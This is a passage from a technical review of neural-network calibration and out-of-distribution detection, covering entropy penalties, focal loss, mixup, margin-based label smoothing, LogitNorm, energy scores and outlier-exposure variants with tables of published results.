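Closeness to the familiar data was more important. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training data. Without this step, a network may learn to separate the two sources by a superficial difference in format, which lowers the loss but doesn't help detect other outliers. However, the closest outliers were not always the best. Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network improved detection of the most difficult test cases but slightly worsened detection of noise.

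Outlier exposure was also harder to apply to datasets with large images and many classes. It worked for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels, and for the Places365 scene classifier. But Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues report in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that the method's inventors could not get it to work on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet with 224 × 224 pixel images.

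## Other loss functions, 2017 to 2023: entropy penalties, focal loss, mixup and logit normalisation

Label smoothing often improves calibration on familiar inputs, whereas outlier exposure does not seem to. But label smoothing uses the same target probability for every training example, easy or hard. From 2017, researchers proposed several other losses that limit confidence in different ways.

### The entropy penalty

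The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of ln K when the prediction is uniform. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted it from the usual loss, so that training rewards higher entropy:

−ln p_y − β H(p)

Because H(p) = ln K − KL(p‖u), subtracting β · H(p) from the loss is the same as adding β · KL(p‖u), up to a constant. Label smoothing adds KL(u‖p), the same divergence with its arguments reversed. KL(u‖p) weights every class equally, so it becomes very large if any class has a probability near zero. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so classes with almost no probability contribute almost nothing. If a prediction splits its probability equally between two of ten classes, KL(p‖u) is only 1.6, but KL(u‖p)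 is infinite. The entropy penalty therefore lets a network give most classes almost no probability if it spreads the probability across the rest.

The entropy penalty restrains very high confidence less than label smoothing does. It penalises KL(p‖u), where p is the prediction and u is the uniform distribution, while label smoothing penalises KL(u‖p). If a ten-class prediction gives 99% to one class and divides the rest equally, KL(p‖u) is 2.2 and KL(u‖p) is 3.8. At 99.99%, KL(p‖u) rises only to 2.3, close to its maximum, while KL(u‖p) doubles to 8.0.

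The best logit gap is still finite. If the wrong classes all have equal logits and the labelled class's logit exceeds theirs by g, the derivative of the loss with respect to g is (1 − p)(βgp − 1), where p is the labelled class's probability. The loss is lowest where gp = 1/β. With β = 0.1 and ten classes, the best gap is about 10 and the best confidence is 99.96%, compared with 91% for label smoothing at α = 0.1.

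Pereyra and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy. They tuned β separately for each task, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 2.5. In the table, TIMIT is a set of speech recordings, and higher numbers are better only for BLEU.

| Task | Measure | Dropout alone | With label smoothing | With entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
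| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English to German | BLEU | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT | Phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |

The penalty helped most in language modelling. On CIFAR-10, it helped only when the researchers trained without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images).

### Focal loss

Focal loss dates from 2017, when Lin and colleagues designed it for object detectors, whose training data are very unbalanced between classes. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the labelled class:

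−(1 − p)^γ ln p

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.51 when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.2, and 0.001 when it gives 0.9, so training concentrates on examples that the network still gets wrong or is unsure about.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a remedy for overconfidence. They showed that the gradient of the focal loss on the weights of the last layer equals the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by:

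g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

With γ = 3, the ratio of the focal loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient is 1.29 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, about 1 at 0.25, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. A network trained with focal loss therefore learns faster from examples it gets badly wrong than it would with cross-entropy, but almost stops learning from those it already gets right with high confidence. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated, its weights became the larger of the two.

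Their second explanation is a bound. For γ ≥ 1, (1 − p)^γ is at least 1 − γp, and from this they derived:

focal loss ≥ KL(q‖p) − γ H(p)

Here q is the target distribution. The claim that focal loss also encourages high entropy rests on the resemblance between the right-hand side and the loss of Pereyra and colleagues with β = γ. The bound is weak evidence for this claim, because lowering the left-hand side need not lower the right. For a single one-hot target, focal loss still reaches its minimum of zero only at p = 1, so no finite logit gap minimises it. The shrinking gradient better explains why confidence rises less in practice.

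### Results with focal loss

Most of the comparisons set γ to 5 for examples whose labelled class has a probability below 0.2, and to 3 otherwise. The table gives some of the results. Here, the researchers chose each temperature to minimise ECE on held-out examples. The text networks are a convolutional network for 20 Newsgroups and, for SST, a Tree-LSTM, which follows the grammatical structure of a sentence.

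| Data and network | Error, cross-entropy | Error, focal | ECE, cross-entropy | After scaling | ECE, focal | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.95% | 4.98% | 4.35% | 1.35% | 1.55% | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.30% | 23.22% | 17.52% | 3.42% | 4.50% | 2.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 22.73% | 22.51% | 19.05% | 4.43% | 8.56% | 4.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 49.81% | 49.06% | 15.32% | 5.48% | 1.76% | 1.76% |
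| 20 Newsgroups | 26.68% | 27.98% | 17.92% | 2.39% | 6.92% | 2.19% |
| SST | 12.85% | 12.80% | 7.37% | 2.62% | 9.19% | 1.83% |

Focal loss changed accuracy little except on 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy fell by 1.3 points. It greatly reduced ECE on images, but on SST it made ECE worse before temperature scaling. The best temperature on SST was 0.7, so the network was underconfident. After scaling, focal loss had the lower ECE in all 11 combinations of data and network that Mukhoti and colleagues tested, but in five of them the difference was less than a third of a point.

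They also tested whether prediction entropy could separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from new-class inputs (SVHN house numbers) and from shifted inputs (CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise). The table gives the AUROC before temperature scaling, which changed it by less than 2.5 points.

| Images to detect | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-110 | 61.7% | 68.7% | 90.8% |
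| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 96.8% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 77.5% | 72.2% | 85.1% |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 81.1% | 71.1% | 87.1% |

Focal loss did best in all four rows, but its advantage on SVHN was 29 points for one network and 1.5 for the other. The AUROC for noisy images shows only that the network was less confident on them than on clean ones, not whether the drop in confidence matched the drop in accuracy.

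### Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not a proper scoring rule for any γ above zero. Suppose there are two classes and the first has a true probability of 0.9. If the network gives it a probability of x, the expected loss with γ = 1 is:

−0.9(1 − x) ln x − 0.1x ln(1 − x)

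Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of one is 0.9. If a network predicts 0.9 for that class, its expected focal loss with γ = 1 is 0.217. The loss is lowest, at 0.167, when the network predicts 0.77, so a network that minimises it exactly is underconfident by 13 points. With γ = 3, the prediction that minimises the loss is 0.65.

Mukhoti and colleagues noted that focal loss is not proper in general, but that the best prediction for a one-hot target equals the target. Although this holds for a single label, similar inputs can have different labels, as with the blurred cat discussed earlier. The best prediction then minimises their average loss and no longer equals the true probability.

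Perfect training with focal loss still leads to the most accurate classifier, because the ranking of the classes does not change. The true probabilities are also recoverable. At the minimum, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each class's probability must be the same for all classes, which gives:

πₖ = [pₖ / g(pₖ, γ)] / Σⱼ [pⱼ / g(pⱼ, γ)]

This uses the same function g as the gradient. In the two-class example, it turns 0.77 back into 0.9. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that an ideal network trained with focal loss is underconfident whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 1, although with many classes it can be overconfident at low confidence.

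Like label smoothing, focal loss can improve calibration by offsetting overconfidence from overfitting. The best γ for ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. With only a tenth of the training data, the best γ for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets produce more overfitting, so they need more correction. On most of 30 other datasets, focal loss gave a worse ECE than cross-entropy, and the formula brought it back to about the cross-entropy level.

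### Mixup

Mixup, another method from 2017, changes the inputs and the targets together. Each training example is a blend of two random examples i and j, with a share s of the first:

- input: s·xᵢ + (1 − s)·xⱼ
- target: s·qᵢ + (1 − s)·qⱼ

Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two images and their labels, where s is the first image's share. If s = 0.7, a cat and a dog become an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Each training step draws s from a Beta(a, a) distribution. A small value of a usually gives blends close to one of the originals, while a = 1 makes every value of s equally likely. Unlike label smoothing, mixup softens a target only as much as it blends the image, and it gives the remaining probability to the other image's class.

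In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested how mixup affects calibration. The table shows their results for an 18-layer ResNet. The smaller value of a was 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, and the weight of the entropy penalty was 0.1 and 1.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
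| Mixup, smaller a | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, a = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |
| Entropy penalty | 95.6% | 4.6% | 78.5% | 60% |

Mixup raised accuracy by about one point, more than the other methods. Its effect on ECE was small because the ordinary networks were already fairly well calibrated, and with a = 1 it made the networks underconfident. The entropy penalty's ECE of 60% on CIFAR-100 fits the earlier formula. With β = 1 and 100 classes, the confidence that minimises the loss is only 28%, far below the network's 78% accuracy.

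Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the blended images or the blended targets improved calibration by blending only the images and giving each blend the one-hot label of the nearer original. The improvement in calibration disappeared, so the soft targets are necessary. Blended images also help prevent memorisation, because the network rarely sees the same blend twice. With full mixup, ECE did not rise even over 1,000 epochs of training.

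They also trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested how well its confidence distinguished new inputs from familiar ones. Mixup raised the AUROC from 81% to 83% on unseen ImageNet classes and from 73% to 96% on random noise. Temperature scaling lowered it to 56% and 54%, respectively. The researchers' explanation was that scaling reduces confidence on both familiar and new inputs. But that alone would not change how the inputs rank, and scaling hardly affected AUROC in experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, so the result may be peculiar to this network.

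### A limit on logit gaps

Label smoothing pulls the logit gap towards one best value. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argued that label smoothing, focal loss and the entropy penalty all approximate a penalty that pushes every gap towards zero, including gaps that are already small. For label smoothing, they showed that KL(u‖p) and the average distance of the logits from the largest one differ by at most ln K, apart from a constant. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, penalises only gaps larger than a margin m:

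−ln p_y + λ Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m)

They used λ = 0.1 throughout and m = 6 or 10. With ten classes and m = 6, confidence on a training example can rise to 98% without penalty, and beyond that the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy gradient. Below 98%, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, so a perfect fit is underconfident by at most about 2 points, compared with up to 9 for label smoothing at α = 0.1.

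The table shows results on CUB's bird photographs, with a 101-layer ResNet, and on 20 Newsgroups. Focal loss used γ = 3 and label smoothing used α = 0.05.

| Loss | CUB accuracy | CUB ECE | After scaling | News accuracy | News ECE | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.1% | 6.75% | 2.00% | 67.0% | 22.75% | 3.01% |
| Label smoothing | 74.5% | 5.16% | 3.05% | 67.1% | 8.07% | 3.69% |
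| Focal loss | 72.9% | 8.41% | 2.45% | 66.1% | 10.80% | 3.33% |
| Margin-based | 74.6% | 2.78% | 1.72% | 67.9% | 5.40% | 2.09% |

The margin-based loss was best on every measure, though it beat cross-entropy by less than one point after temperature scaling. The entropy penalty with a weight of 0.1 left ECE on 20 Newsgroups at 23%, as expected from a penalty that allows a logit gap of 10.

The margin also needed less exact tuning than the smoothing rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.6% with m = 10 and 3.0% with m = 20, compared with 3.7% with cross-entropy alone. Label smoothing gave 3.2% at α = 0.05, but 6.5% at 0.1, 12.1% at 0.2 and 18.0% at 0.3, although accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%. For the last three rates, the earlier formula for a perfect fit, α times the difference between accuracy and 1/K, predicts similar values of 6.5, 13.0 and 19.5 points. Liu and colleagues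 did not test the margin on shifted inputs.

### Logits of fixed length

The logits of an input form a vector, which has a direction and a length, ‖z‖ = √(Σ zₖ²). Scaling up the logits, as in the earlier examples, changes only the length. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, identified this growth in length as a cause of overconfidence. Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length before computing the cross-entropy:

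−ln [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / (τ‖z‖))]

Every normalised logit vector has length 1/τ, so multiplying all of an example's logits by the same positive number does not change the loss. The network can lower the loss only by turning the vector further towards the right class. The formula amounts to temperature scaling during training, with a separate temperature of τ‖z‖ for each example.

The constant τ limits how high confidence can go. The labelled class's logit can exceed all the others by at most √(K/(K − 1))/τ, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, confidence can therefore reach only 24% at τ = 1 but 99.98% at τ = 0.1. Fixing the length of the logit vector removes the easiest way for training to increase confidence, although high confidence is still possible when τ is small.

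### The 2021 objection

All these methods aim to produce a network whose confidence needs little correction. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) objected in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that these networks are harder to correct after training, so an overconfident network corrected with temperature scaling may end up better calibrated.

They trained networks with cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, and an L1 penalty on the logits (the sum of their absolute values). For each penalty, they chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling. The table shows ECE before and after scaling, averaged over five runs.

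| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% → 0.72% | 1.84% → 1.35% | 1.85% → 1.22% | 1.01% → 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 2.93% → 2.71% | 3.00% → 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 8.07% → 3.92% | 2.34% → 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% → 3.11% | 5.85% → 5.22% | 13.31% → 2.71% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

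Cross-entropy was the worst on every dataset before scaling and the best on three of the four afterwards, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. The researchers also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same range. With binning, cross-entropy had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets.

Their explanation is that the penalties erase differences between easy and hard inputs. Suppose a network is right on 99% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it is 85% confident on all of them, its mean confidence nearly matches its accuracy of 84.5%, and its ECE is only 0.5%. But no temperature can raise its confidence on the easy inputs and lower it on the hard ones. A network that is 99.9% confident on the easy inputs and 95% on the hard ones has a worse ECE, but its confidence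 still differs between the two groups.

To test this, Wang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each training example by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range, and examples learned early were distinguishable from those learned late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty compressed these logits into a narrow range, which made the two groups hard to distinguish. Losing this distinction could also harm the ranking of right and wrong answers. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors.

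Wang and colleagues then tried the opposite of focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, which gives more weight to examples on which the network is already confident. ECE was generally higher than with cross-entropy before scaling, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it was lower after scaling. On 20 Newsgroups, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best, so making a network more overconfident does not always help.

### How well the objection holds up

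For label smoothing, other experiments support the objection. Mukhoti and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had a higher ECE than the cross-entropy networks in all 11 comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same on the bird photographs and 20 Newsgroups.

The evidence on focal loss conflicts. After scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in every comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, but a higher one in all four by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues may have put focal loss at a disadvantage by choosing γ for low ECE before scaling. This led them to use γ = 5 on 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy fell from 73% to 59%, which makes that network a poor test of the method.

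Much of the advantage that Mukhoti and colleagues found for focal loss on Tiny-ImageNet seems to come from a weak cross-entropy baseline. Their ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy had 50% accuracy and an ECE of 5.5% after scaling, compared with 1.8% for focal loss. When Liu and colleagues trained the same type of network with cross-entropy, it had 65% accuracy and an ECE of 1.9% after scaling, almost the same as the 1.7% for focal loss.

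Temperature scaling may also be the wrong correction for focal loss. On an artificial three-class problem with known probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a large error, while their formula removed almost all of it. This mismatch cannot fully explain Wang and colleagues' results, because focal loss still did worse with histogram binning, which does not depend on the shape of the distortion.

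The margin-based loss is the best counterexample to the objection, since it still did better than cross-entropy after scaling on both the bird and news datasets. It does not penalise logit gaps below its margin, so it may preserve more of the difference between easy and hard inputs, although Liu and colleagues did not test this directly.

*h-calibration* (2025), which proposes a correction applied after training, argues that methods that discourage confidence or increase entropy have no guaranteed connection to measures of miscalibration and require retraining the network.

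## Choosing and making outliers, 2020 to 2026

From 2020, researchers tried other losses in place of outlier exposure's uniform target for outliers. They also looked for more useful outliers, which they selected, generated, mixed with familiar images or collected during deployment. In all the FPR95 figures below, familiar inputs count as positives.

### The energy score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same 67% confidence as logits of 2, 1 and 0, so confidence contains no information about how high the logits are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used this information by scoring inputs with a quantity called the energy:

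E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −2.4 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and −12.4 for logits of 12, 11 and 10. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 network was 100% confident about a familiar photograph and 99% confident about a house number, but the energies were further apart, at −11.2 and −7.1 respectively.

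The log of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy but a higher largest logit than novel inputs, so adding the two cancels part of the difference.

The energy score needs no retraining. Using it instead of confidence lowered the mean FPR95 over six test sets from 51% to 33% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 80% to 74% for a CIFAR-100 network. It does not help every network. *AOE* compares methods on OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates "near" novel images, which resemble the known classes, from "far" ones such as textures and digits. On its CIFAR-10 networks, energy did worse than confidence. Energy had an FPR95 of 61% on near images and 42% on far ones, compared with 48% and 32% for confidence.

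### Fine-tuning with two margins

Training with the energy brought larger gains. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on cross-entropy plus this penalty:

λ · [average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over familiar examples + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over outliers]

They set λ to 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, so the loss penalises a familiar image only if its energy is above −23 and an outlier only if its energy is below −5. For example, an outlier with an energy of −8 has a penalty of 9 before weighting.

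This loss constrains the class probabilities less than a uniform target does. With ten classes, an outlier has an energy of −5 if every logit is about 2.7, which makes the prediction uniform. It has almost the same energy if one logit is 5 and the other nine are far below zero, which makes the network nearly certain of one class. The energy loss is almost the same for both predictions, so the class probabilities for a school bus can still reflect its resemblance to a truck. But the loss also does not require low confidence on outliers. A user may still see a confident class prediction, and has to check the energy to find out that the input is novel.

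The table compares the mean FPR95 of the two methods. Both used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers and the same fine-tuning schedule.

| Familiar data | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 47.6% |

Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from one test set, the house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 66% to 29%. The gain on the other five sets averaged about 5 points. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Accuracy stayed within half a point of outlier exposure's.

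### Selecting hard outliers

Many randomly collected outliers soon stop being useful, because an outlier hardly changes the weights once the model's prediction on it is nearly uniform. ATOM, a method from 2020, therefore trains on the outliers whose detection scores are uncertain. According to Liu and colleagues, this improved detection of novel images, both unaltered and altered to fool the detector.

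POEM also mines a large pool for outliers near the boundary with the familiar data. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran POEM in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found no benefit. On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, FPR95 was 17.8% for POEM and 13.8% for plain outlier exposure. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, with a much larger version of ImageNet as the pool, the figures were 67.8% and 61.9%. A small pool might explain the CIFAR-10 result, but not the ImageNet one.

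### Generating outliers

VOS needs no outside data because it generates artificial outliers among a network's features instead of as images. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared VOS with other methods on novel images similar to those in CIFAR-100. With familiar images as positives, VOS had an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.8%. Using the largest logit of an ordinary network gave 83.9%, so the artificial outliers brought no gain in this test.

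Other methods start from real outliers. DivOE applies adversarial perturbations, small changes computed to make the outliers harder for the network. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, this lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. These gains are modest, but DivOE was the only outlier selection, generation or mixing method in that comparison that clearly beat plain outlier exposure on both datasets.

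### Mixing outliers with familiar images

MixOE applies mixup to pairs consisting of a familiar image x, with one-hot target q, and an outlier x′. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the formulas, where s is the share of the familiar image and u is the uniform distribution:

- input: s·x + (1 − s)·x′
- target: s·q + (1 − s)·u

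The target is the same as in label smoothing with α = 1 − s. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier, a ten-class network has a target of 0.73 for "cat" and 0.03 for every other class. Confidence should therefore fall gradually in the region between the familiar data and the outliers, where novel classes that resemble the known ones are likely to lie.

Shinohara and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, aircraft and butterflies, withholding some classes to use as novel inputs. They took the outliers from a collection of about 2.4 million web images, after removing those three categories. MixOE's FPR95 was 3.5% on birds, 1.2% on aircraft and 1.4% on butterflies. The experiment did not include plain outlier exposure, so it doesn't show how much the mixing contributed.

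Blending the two images' logits instead of the images raised FPR95 to 12.8%, 5.9% and 3.5%. Penalizing differences between a blended image's logits and the blend of the two images' separate logits worked better. With this penalty, ordinary MixOE's FPR95 on birds fell to 0.4%, though accuracy on the known birds fell from 84.9% to 79.6%. On aircraft, both detection and accuracy improved slightly.

Mixing has often hurt detection on more general image collections. On near novel images, *AOE* reports an FPR95 for MixOE of 51% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20% and 31% for plain outlier exposure. Shen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on CIFAR-10, but MixOE's FPR95 was 8 points higher on ImageNet.

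### Outlier sets that contain known classes

A deployed system constantly receives inputs, and the novel ones would make realistic outliers, but they arrive unlabelled and mixed with familiar inputs. WOODS, a method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains on such mixtures. Large web collections pose a similar problem, because removing every picture of a known class takes a lot of work.

The earlier formula for the ideal output shows the effect of contamination. Suppose 95% of the outlier set consists of familiar images and λ is 0.5. For familiar inputs, this has the same effect as label smoothing with α = 0.32. An ideal ten-class network would then be 71% confident about a clear familiar image and 10% confident about a true outlier, so the two would still be easy to separate. In practice, training data are limited and include few true outliers, so contamination does more damage.

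Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, proposed a loss that reduces the influence of the familiar images. They start from the Taylor series of the logarithm:

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The usual outlier penalty, the average of −ln pₖ over the classes, has no upper limit. Fukuda and Aizawa keep it finite by using only the first t terms of the series for −ln pₖ. (Their paper prints n! where the series has n, which does not change the argument.) The model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one class for familiar images in the outlier set, and the shortened penalty is almost flat for such predictions.

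For example, if a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally, the derivative with respect to the leading logit is 0.89 for the usual penalty but only 0.009 with ten terms of the series. At 50%, the two values are 0.40 and 0.15. The network therefore learns mainly from images about which it is already somewhat unsure. But it also learns little from the true outliers on which it is most overconfident, because the loss cannot distinguish them from familiar images.

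To test the method on CIFAR-10, Fukuda and Aizawa used half of the training images as labelled examples and put the other half in the outlier set. The table shows the mean FPR95 over six test sets.

| Share of true outliers in the outlier set | Outlier exposure | Shortened series |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 16.8% | 8.7% |

With equal numbers of outliers and familiar images, plain outlier exposure already had a mean FPR95 of 6.6%, and the new loss improved on it less. On house numbers, it lowered FPR95 from 2.5% to 2.1%. Fukuda and Aizawa also report better results than WOODS at the levels of contamination they tested. The method is most useful when true outliers are a small minority, which is likely for data collected in deployment.

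### How few outliers are enough

The 2018 experiments suggested that outliers need to be varied, although going beyond about 30 classes barely helped. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that a very small set of outliers can be enough for a related task, one-class anomaly detection, in which the familiar data have no class labels and the system only has to decide whether an input is normal. In the usual test, one class of a dataset is normal and all the others are anomalies.

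An ordinary two-class classifier, trained to separate normal images from random photographs, beat the best previous method on ImageNet with just 256 random photographs. Earlier work had typically used tens of thousands. With a single well-chosen outlier, the AUROC was still 79.3%, though an image picked at random should not be expected to do as well.

With fewer than 32 outliers, a different loss worked better than the classifier. The network maps an input x to a vector φ(x), and the loss sets the probability that x is normal to exp(−‖φ(x)‖²). Normal images must therefore lie close to the origin, while anomalies may lie anywhere else. An ordinary classifier divides the space in two, so an anomaly unlike the training outliers can easily fall on the normal side.

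A few outliers suffice only under favourable conditions. Liznerski and colleagues needed more when they combined many classes into one varied normal class. Random photographs were of little use for detecting unusual textures or manufacturing defects, such as a damaged screw. In the standard ImageNet test, both the outliers and the anomalies are photographs of everyday things, so even a small random sample represents the anomalies fairly well. Success with a few outliers in that test therefore doesn't show that the variety of outliers is unimportant for classifiers with many known classes.

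The researchers also detected anomalies without any training images. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to judge whether a picture matched "a photo of a" followed by the normal class better than "a photo of something". This gave the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They caution that a pretrained model may already have seen the kinds of objects used as anomalies in the test.

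### After the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

After 80 Million Tiny Images became unavailable, researchers chose different replacements. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) used the cleaned subset of 300,000 images for ethical reasons, as did Fukuda and Aizawa. Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, and *AOE* followed OpenOOD in using 597 classes from the same collection.

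The choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. Liu et al. and Shen et al. both fine-tuned Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and used five of the same test sets. The table shows the mean FPR95 on those five.

| Outliers used in training | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images (Liu and colleagues) | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (Shen and colleagues) | 13.8% | 18.2% |

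Energy fine-tuning clearly outperformed outlier exposure with the original outliers but did clearly worse with the new ones. Other differences between the experiments, such as the choice of margins, may have contributed. Results from before and after the withdrawal are therefore not directly comparable, even when the familiar data and test sets are the same. Shen and colleagues also found that energy fine-tuning did worse on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 66.9% compared with 61.9% for outlier exposure.

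The new outliers can also make some tests easier. OpenOOD takes its near novel images for CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The training outliers come from other Tiny ImageNet classes, so they share a source with some of the test images. In *AOE*, outlier exposure lowered FPR95 for CIFAR-100 from 55% to 31% on near images, but only from 59% to 55% on far ones, which are supposed to be easier to detect.

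### Softened predictions as targets

Adaptive confidence outlier exposure, the method in *AOE*, replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction on the outlier, softened by a temperature T. If the network gives an image of a school bus logits of 4 for "truck", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", its probability for "truck" is 94%. With T = 4, the target for "truck" is 54%, compared with 33% for a uniform target, so the next training step lowers the network's confidence but preserves more of what it has learned about the bus's resemblance to a truck.

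The network learns T during training, between 1 and 10. One part of the loss pulls the softened prediction towards uniform, and the other pulls the network's prediction towards the softened one. For any T above 1, both parts reach zero only when the prediction is uniform. The outlier loss therefore has the same minimum as before, and the method mainly changes how strongly training pushes towards it and the path it takes.

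The table compares FPR95 on OpenOOD. Each column heading gives the familiar data and the type of novel image. ImageNet-200 has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other 800 serve as outliers. The ordinary network uses no outliers, and neither does LogitNorm, which keeps the logit vector at a fixed length during training. One version of the new method updates T and the weights together, and another alternates between them.

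| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| LogitNorm | 29.3% | 13.8% | 62.9% | 53.6% | 57.8% | 25.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| Adaptive targets, together | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 33.1% |
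| Adaptive targets, alternating | 18.4% | 11.9% | 30.6% | 45.7% | 50.5% | 34.6% |

Both versions improved on outlier exposure in every column, but usually by less than three points. The abstract quotes the better version's improvement for each column, so no single version achieves all of them. The largest improvement, about 9 points on far images for CIFAR-100, doesn't depend on learning the temperature. Fixed temperatures of 4.5 and 5.5 gave similar averages there (46.3% and 45.6%), though the results varied much more between runs.

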